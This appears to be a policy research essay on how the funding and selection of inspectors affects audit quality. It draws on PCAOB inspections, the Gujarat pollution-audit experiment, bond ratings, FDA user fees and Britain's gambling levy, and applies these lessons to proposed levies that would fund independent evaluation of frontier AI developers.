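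By November 2026 the board had adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, about 12% below its 2025 budget, and was waiting for the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) quotes Logothetis as wanting to "get back to the basics" of rigorous audits. Atkins had called for a return to basics in his January statement on the previous budget. Logothetis may simply agree with him, since the SEC was unlikely to appoint a chair who didn't.

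Other changes fit Atkins's wish for simpler regulation. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board also proposed to drop a rule adopted in 2024 that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality control system, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good system could improve thousands of audits that inspectors never see. But a firm can have an impressive system on paper and still do careless work, which inspectors discover by reading the files.

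### Did inspections improve audits?

Many foreign companies list their shares in the US, but some countries would not let the board inspect those companies' local auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 paper, *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors had already been better. Countries that refused inspections may still have changed in other ways during the same years.

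*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, a 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after the board began overseeing auditors. If a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price should rise further when investors believe the figures. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial years ended and when the board first inspected their auditors. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun. This is evidence of greater confidence, which is not quite the same as better audits, but investors have a strong reason to be careful about which accounts they trust because they can lose money on false ones.

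Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by studying audits of internal controls, the procedures companies use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors criticised more of an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients whose accounts did contain errors. The firm was therefore finding more real problems, rather than protecting itself by criticising every client.

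The three studies used different measures and all found improvement, so inspections probably do make audits better. But the studies do not show that fee funding caused the improvement. A board with the same inspectors and legal powers might have done just as well on a budget from Congress, as long as Congress kept funding it.

### Was enforcement too weak?

The board criticised the big audit firms far more often than it punished them. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted more than 800 seriously defective audits that inspectors had found at the four largest US firms since the board began. Over the same period, the board had brought fewer than 20 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees. Some defective audits are honest mistakes that don't deserve a penalty, but the gap is so large that a big firm had little reason to fear a fine for poor work.

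Enforcement later became tougher and then slowed. Penalties in auditing cases totaled $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The board completed 73% of the year's auditing cases in the first six months. The slowdown coincided with chair Erica Williams's departure in July, although cases can take years and half a year is a short period to judge. McKenna expected the smaller 2026 budget to constrain enforcement further.

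The board's legal power to discipline auditors has held up so far. In September 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled in its favour in a case that grew out of disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Its new strategy concentrates enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That would direct limited staff towards the worst cases, but a careless audit may cause no visible loss for years, and fining auditors only after investors have lost money does little to protect those investors.

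## Does it matter who pays and picks the inspector?

US listed companies still hire and pay the auditors that the PCAOB inspects. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers instead assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other experts recheck some of their measurements. False reports that a factory met the pollution limits fell by about 80%, and the worst polluters cut their emissions. A study of bond ratings, which gives weaker evidence of the same problem, found that one agency's ratings rose when it began charging the companies it rated.

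### How Gujarat's factories bought good reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

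Many auditors appear to have skipped the measurements, judging by what they were paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more work. The board, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

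Working with the board, the researchers studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest under the old one for comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
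| Fee | By agreement, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The rechecks, which the researchers called backchecks, were unannounced. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor on how far its readings were from the rechecks:

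difference for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the recheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees.

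### What the rechecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The old system's auditors reported 7% of these plants above the limit, but the rechecks found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. A reading just under the limit attracts little attention, and inventing one is cheaper than measuring. Auditors seem to have invented readings even for some very clean plants.

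For all pollutants together, Duflo and colleagues measured false compliance as a gap:

false compliance = share of audit readings within the limit − share of recheck readings within the limit

The gap was 28.8 percentage points under the old system and 5.4 under the new one, a reduction of 81%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

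About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

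The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained above it. These plants also risked the board's harshest penalties. Closure notices and orders to disconnect a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of the board's actions for readings up to one and a half times the limit, but over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory expected a serious penalty.

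### Why no single change gets the credit

Each plant in the new system got all the changes in force at the time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. If readings were rechecked but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient. Without checks, an auditor might simply have kept a higher fee or passed it back to the plant.

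The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system had been falling through the first year, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although it started for all of them at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old system also reported more accurately at such plants, probably because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

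The experiment therefore supports a pooled fund with assigned inspectors and independent checks, but gives little support for pooling the money while firms still choose their inspectors.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to show this, and called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". The blogger noted that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small engineering works, such as school buildings. The size of the result was hard to guess, though, even if its direction was easy, and the old system resembled the usual arrangement in financial auditing and many other industries, where the firm hires and pays its auditor. But the same reform would probably achieve less in an industry where auditors charge enough to do the work and mostly do it.

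### The part that Gujarat left out

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission because the court had created the audit system. The reforms began in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence which auditor inspects which factory. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

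Gujarat had not adopted the on-site rechecks by 2019. Instead, board officials read the audit reports themselves, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a funder of the study. Officials gave no reason, but the brief suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Reading a report won't reveal a plausible invented number. The 80% reduction came from a system with rechecks, so it is not a good guide to how well the statewide version works.

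Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform and changed nothing. Neither had Gujarat's court order or its existing supply of auditors.

### When bond issuers started paying for their ratings

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark:

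effect of the switch = (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, after July 1974) − (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, before)

Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds, and afterwards there was no difference. A general improvement in the bonds' quality can't explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which in 1974 saved an issuer $51,000 a year on a bond issue of about $51 million, so the bias on any one bond was small.

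The comparison doesn't show which agency had been right. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, and the new fees might have paid for better analysis. But its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. Better analysis would not obviously have raised the ratings of only those bonds.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, arguing that it gives the market a stronger and less biased signal. It points out that even in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because the order would be the same if every grade were one step too high.

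Credit ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), a working paper, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so those investors benefit when a risky, high-interest bond gets a high rating. Making a different interested party pay may therefore only change the direction of the bias, or may leave even the direction unchanged.

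Changing the timing of the fee is a smaller reform. Duflo and colleagues mention that in 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings up front. An issuer that dislikes its grade then can't withhold the fee, but it can still take its next bond to another agency.

### What drug companies' fees bought

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies help pay for the reviews, and in return the FDA had to decide most applications by a deadline. By the late 1990s the target was to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months, with six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

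Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' warnings that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US can't take its application to a more lenient agency, so the FDA doesn't have the same motive as an auditor in Gujarat. But the companies were paying for faster service, which the FDA had promised to provide.

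In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how long the FDA took to approve new types of drug, using all those it reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. This cluster of approvals resembles the readings just below Gujarat's pollution limit, since the target appears to have shaped the result in both cases. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that drug safety might improve if reviews depended less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources".

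Carpenter blames deadlines rather than money, and the study fits that view better than it fits the critics' warning. The fee system covered both the drugs approved just before a deadline and those approved at other times in the same years, so industry funding alone can't explain why the first group did worse. However, Congress introduced the deadlines and the fees together. The critics may therefore have been right that the funding arrangement affected safety, but because of the conditions attached to the money rather than any wish to please the companies.

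The deadlines may not have done any harm either. Difficult applications take longer, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they may involve riskier drugs regardless of when the FDA decides. Nobody assigned drugs to early or late decisions at random. The FDA could also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but a reviewer who suspects a danger and has only a few weeks left may not find enough evidence to justify a rejection.

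### Britain's gambling levy

Gambling companies in Britain used to fund research into gambling harm and its prevention and treatment. Their licences required them to contribute but let them choose the amount, according to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. The UK government replaced this arrangement with a compulsory levy on 6 April 2025, under *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025). It wanted to increase spending and give researchers steady funding that the industry did not control.

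The levy is a percentage of gross gambling yield, the money a company keeps after paying out winnings but before paying its operating costs. The rates below come from a guide by the law firm CMS, *UK Government’s 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*.

| Type of business | Rate | Payment on a yield of £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% | £1.1 million |
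| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £500,000 |
| Adult gaming centres, bingo halls and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Most other licence holders, including society lotteries | 0.1% | £100,000 |

The gambling levy's rates reflect the harm associated with each kind of gambling and the cost of running it, as explained in Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024). The National Lottery pays nothing. CMS expected the levy to raise £90–100 million a year by 2027.

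Companies have no say in who receives this money. The Gambling Commission distributes it under the government's direction. Half goes to the National Health Service in England and to bodies in Scotland and Wales, mainly for treatment, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. Another 30% goes to prevention, and 20% to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

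The change has not been smooth. The government chose NHS England to commission treatment but is now dissolving it (SBC News, 2025). In December 2025, ministers still expected the new research centre to launch formally in April 2026, a year after the levy began (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government had also said in advance that existing treatment services needed protection during the transition.

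The levy is also set as a percentage of gambling yield, so if prevention cuts yield by 10%, the levy's income falls by 10% too. A pro rata assessment with a fixed total, like the PCAOB's, would avoid this problem. The levy shows one way to replace voluntary payments, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved research or reduced harm.

### Applying these results to AI testing

Several proposals for AI, including Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund, would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for doing so, but it relied on conditions that AI testing often lacks.

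The experiment had a ready supply of inspectors. There were 42 audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. By contrast, OpenAI named only four assessors for its first embedded assessments, and few other organisations could do their work. An evaluator also has to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, so assigning a new one each year would waste much of that effort. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors.

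A fixed fee is also harder to set for AI evaluations than for the Gujarat audits. Textile factories made up about 90% of the Gujarat plants in both groups, so one price covered most audits. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs a different amount from examining how a company monitors its AI agents. A flat fee could tempt evaluators to do the cheaper parts thoroughly and neglect the rest.

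Rechecking works well for some AI tests. A second team, given the same access, could run the same questions on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But much of what METR does at Anthropic is open-ended investigation, in which two competent teams might honestly reach different conclusions. No measurement can settle which team is right, which also makes it difficult to pay a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, that could mean planting a known flaw in a model. Missing the flaw would raise doubts about a team's work, though a team that found it would not necessarily find unknown flaws.

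None of this helps if the developer won't let the evaluator in. Even in Gujarat, where a factory risked closure for failing to submit an audit, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. The new system did not significantly raise the share that submitted one. Developers can mostly still refuse access without breaking any law, which makes it hard to take away their say over who evaluates them. A truthful report may also change little unless a regulator can act on it, as the European AI Office now can.

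In the bond study, S&P's ratings rose where the expected fees were higher. This concern applies most directly to evaluators that sell their services, and an AI evaluator with only a few possible customers would depend heavily on each. The bias might also be harder to detect than in a bond rating, because two long reports on a model are harder to compare than two grades.

The drug study is a reason to look at what developers would get in return for a levy. They release models quickly and could reasonably ask for a guarantee that testing will take no more than, say, three weeks. An evaluator whose budget depended on meeting that deadline might leave its hardest questions unanswered to finish on time, even if no developer had chosen it or threatened its funding.

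## Which levies on AI developers exist or have been proposed?

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge the largest frontier developers for the cost of running the state office that oversees them. The money will not go to evaluators or watchdogs. A bill in the US Congress would make developers hire and pay their own outside auditors, and would charge them for a national register of developers. Two other proposals would pool developers' money and let someone else choose the evaluators, but payment would be voluntary under both.

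| Scheme | Who pays | Base of the charge | Who spends the money | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | "Pro rata shares" of the office's costs, with no measure defined | The Department of Financial Services | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, registration fee | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | The cost of the register, with no rule for dividing it | The Department of Commerce | Bill of July 2026 |
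| FRONTIER Act, audits and assessments | Each developer, for its own | The price in the contract | The developer | The same bill |
| AI evaluation clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | An industry fee | A federal clearinghouse | Proposal of September 2026 |
| AI Assessment Fund | Leading AI companies, with help from donors | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | An independent non-profit | Proposal of July 2025 |

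### New York's pro rata assessment

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, bars "large frontier developers" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the state's costs. Large frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act places its heaviest duties on them, including publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the dangers they have found in using their own models internally. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she signed negotiated changes on 27 March 2026, according to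 the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A single sentence in New York's Act creates the levy, under which large frontier developers are to be "assessed in pro rata shares by the department to defray the operating expenses" of administering the Act, including indirect costs. The legislature set no cap on the total and left open which measure of size determines each developer's share. Michigan divides its charge according to residential revenue, and the PCAOB uses market value.

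The choice could matter a great deal. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and three companies pay for it. A start-up has revenue of $2 billion, all from AI, a larger AI company has $38 billion, and a conglomerate has $360 billion, of which $20 billion comes from AI.

| Measure | Start-up | AI company | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole group | $50,000 | $950,000 | $9,000,000 |
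| Revenue from AI | $333,000 | $6,333,000 | $3,333,000 |
| Equal shares | $3,333,000 | $3,333,000 | $3,333,000 |

Group revenue is the easiest measure to check, and the Act already uses it to decide who counts as large. But the conglomerate would then pay 90% of the bill, mostly because of its non-AI businesses. AI revenue would be fairer but harder to audit, because a company that puts a model into its search engine or office software has to decide how much of the income came from the model. Equal shares would be simple, though they stretch the usual meaning of "pro rata". Because the total is fixed, the companies have opposing interests in the choice of formula.

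The office has the power to write rules that would settle this. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, warned developers that assessment payments "require attention" but gave no formula or amount. The total would have been hard to predict anyway, because the office was still being set up. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the office had just made its first full-time appointment, a deputy director, and that more staff would follow.

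### Collecting the money and spending it

A company that files its disclosure statement late, or leaves false information in it, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. For an unpaid assessment, the office may instead levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" after a hearing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, reads this as recovery of the debt. On that reading, a company that refused to pay a $9 million assessment would end up paying only the $9 million. The words could also mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would bring the total to $18 million.

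The ban on operating without payment is a much bigger threat, but the Act does not explain how the office would make a company switch off its models in New York. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that failed to register. The PCAOB's rules are clearer because a company's auditor cannot sign a clean opinion while the company's fee is overdue.

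The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will receive reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours, review them, keep a public list of large developers and publish a yearly report from 2028. The levy pays for state staff to read what developers submit. The Act requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't fund the evaluators or set terms for how developers pay them.

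New York is financing its own testing separately. In November Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million "in donations and capital". Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from a public-private partnership, and that the centre can study only what companies make public. The centre therefore has money but lacks the access to unreleased models that METR has at Anthropic without any payment. If DIGIT paid the centre to review frameworks, it could perhaps count the expense as a cost of administering the Act and pass it on to developers. That would be the most direct way to fund outside experts from this levy, though the Act does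 not mention it.

The levy would also disappear if a court struck down the law or Congress overrode it. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the RAISE Act could be a prime target of President Trump's executive order, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

State lawmakers want to go further with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years and require yearly outside audits, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The current revenue test excludes companies that spend billions on training but sell little. If the bill applied the assessment to all the developers it newly covered, more companies would share the office's costs.

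Other states have focused on who checks developers. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of whether developers comply with it. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern verification organisations and AI auditors, in September 2026. Rules of this kind can include licence or registration fees, but these are not levies on developers. An auditor's licence fee covers the cost of vetting auditors, and the auditor probably passes it on to developers in its prices. Each developer still pays for its own audit, and the fees don't create a common fund to pay for audits of other developers.

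### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply the same approach nationally. It would create two layers of outside checking that developers would arrange themselves.

The first layer covers large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, for example, could conflict with the first condition, depending on how regulators read "financial interest", which the bill does not define.

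The second layer covers very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas the first layer's auditor checks whether the company kept them. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not see a bad report first and bargain over it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

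The bill would require developers to give an IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, addressing a problem that the voluntary assessments of 2026 left open. Developers that refuse access, or fail to retain an IVO at all, could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

The bill is less firm about money. Its ban on payment by results appears in the rules for compliance auditors, while for IVOs it tells the department to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make applicants disclose their sources of income. An applicant must show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, but its income would then come from contracts with companies in that industry. Regulators could reconcile the two by limiting the share of income from any one developer. But very few companies are likely to meet the thresholds for very large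 developers, so an IVO with a strict limit might struggle to find enough clients.

The licence does give an IVO a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke it if models that the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from each of three developers, and one of them will leave unless it gets a lenient report. A strict IVO keeps $20 million a year. A lenient one keeps $30 million, or nothing if it loses its licence:

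(1 − p) × $30 million > $20 million when p < 1/3

Leniency is profitable in that year if p, the chance of losing the licence, is below one third. The threshold is lower for an IVO that also considers later years, since it would lose those contracts too. The department would need to find lenient reports, and the bill lets it order a fresh assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. Unannounced rechecks served a similar purpose in Gujarat.

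A recheck in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, but the FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Two honest assessors could disagree widely about that, so the department would find it hard to tell whether a favorable report was lenient or honestly optimistic.

Supporters expect competition to raise standards. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill is valuable mainly because it creates a market for verification, making AI verification a profession independent of developers and industry-run bodies. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the policy non-profit Fathom, describes a similar model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed organisations compete to verify them. The argument is strong on supply, because few organisations can do this work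 now and a legal duty to hire them would give investors and researchers a reason to found more. It is weaker on quality, because the developers are the customers. In Gujarat, factories had many competing auditors to choose from and used that choice to find lenient ones.

The drafters seem to have anticipated the difficulty. They would require the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. The office could recommend that someone else choose the IVO, but Congress would have to pass another law to make that change.

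### A fee for the register only

The FRONTIER Act contains a levy. Large developers would have to file a yearly disclosure statement, and the department would charge them fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of running that registration system. Developers that operate without a current statement or fail to pay on time would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The penalty for non-payment is clearer than New York's.

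The levy covers only the registration provisions, so it would raise much less than that wording might suggest. The department would also have to license the IVOs, write the rules for them, read their reports and decide when to order a second assessment, but the bill's sections on these tasks include no similar fee. Unless Congress appropriated money for that work, the department could fully fund the registration of developers but have too few staff to supervise their verifiers. New York's levy is broader because it covers the cost of administering the whole Act.

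### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, a September 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that a federal clearinghouse choose auditors instead of developers choosing their own. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, help finance new ones and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. An industry fee would pay for the system.

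Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply vouch for their own products. They write that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on the companies' own tests or on outsiders the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes in Britain and the US also test models.

The proposal is closer than the FRONTIER Act to what worked in Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a pool. The big difference is that the proposal's fee is optional. A developer that joined would pay the fee and give up its choice of auditor, and a rival could avoid both by staying out. The developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. If the clearinghouse had fixed costs, each refusal would also raise the fee for the remaining developers.

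Opting in can still make sense if members get something that others don't. Fathom suggests a trusted signal and greater legal clarity, and governments could also agree to buy AI only from members. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense, and each has a drawback. A company that receives legal protection in return for an audit will want audits that are easy to pass, so the benefit would need to depend on a finding that the company could not influence.

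The memo also raises the question of who would control the clearinghouse. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court rulings have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise, and they want Congress to give agencies a useful role in overseeing private auditors instead. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to political pressure, as the PCAOB has been since its members lost their protection from dismissal. An official who could not rewrite an audit might still assign a friendly auditor. Assigning qualified firms at random, using published software like Gujarat's, would leave less room for that.

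### Is 0.05% of capital spending a good base?

Koivula and Tlaie are the only ones among these proposers to suggest a rate. They would have leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or one dollar in every 2,000, and they put the result at about $10–50 million. Their arithmetic is right for a single company:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

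The two amounts of capital spending are their low and high figures for leading companies in 2025. Five companies in that range would therefore pay between $47.5 million and $250 million a year in total. Even the smallest single payment would equal about 70% of the contributions METR received in 2024 and nearly match the total that developers and philanthropists pledged to the AI Safety Fund in 2023.

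The levy's base is more doubtful than its rate. Koivula and Tlaie want to count spending on general-purpose AI, but their range covers the companies' total capital spending, which also pays for warehouses, offices and data centres that serve other customers. The true yield would be lower. Each company would also decide how much of a shared data centre to count as AI spending, unless an accountant checked.

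Capital spending also misses rented computers. A cloud company that builds a data centre records a capital investment, while a developer that rents the machines records an operating expense. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from other companies, so a charge on capital spending could fall heavily on their suppliers and lightly on them. The FRONTIER Act has a better definition for this purpose, although it uses it only to decide which companies the bill covers. It counts everything spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the accounts treat the spending as capital. A developer at the bill's $10 billion threshold spends an average of $3.33 billion a year, so the same rate would produce:

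0.0005 × $3.33 billion ≈ $1.67 million a year

A higher rate could make up the difference. Either kind of spending has an advantage over revenue as the basis for a levy, because the fund would grow as soon as a company started building larger models, before it sold any.

Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, which would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run it, partly to avoid the competition-law problems that can arise when rivals pool resources. The fund would set standards for assessors and replace those that had worked with one company for a set period. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliated against them. A voluntary fund would have trouble punishing retaliation, because its harshest penalty would be expulsion, and an expelled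 company would no longer have to contribute.

Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from German industry. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. This is a fair example of businesses voluntarily paying for honest inspectors, but brewers had their own reason to want accurate inspection, since a brewer whose boiler exploded lost the boiler and perhaps the brewery. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model, by contrast, would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie partly recognise this, since they also call for laws that would make developers liable for the damage, and for insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that pass credible assessments.

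### A FINRA for AI?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through payments that include a yearly charge on their gross income, charges for their registered staff and a fee on trades. It also keeps the fines it collects, whereas the PCAOB's fines go to scholarships. News reports have also described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body of their own.

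This model has advantages for AI. An industry body can pay salaries that a government office can't, draw on people who have built frontier models, and change its technical standards without waiting for a legislature. Its budget also doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, the kind of vote that ended federal payments to intervenors. Developers might give it information they would hesitate to give the government.

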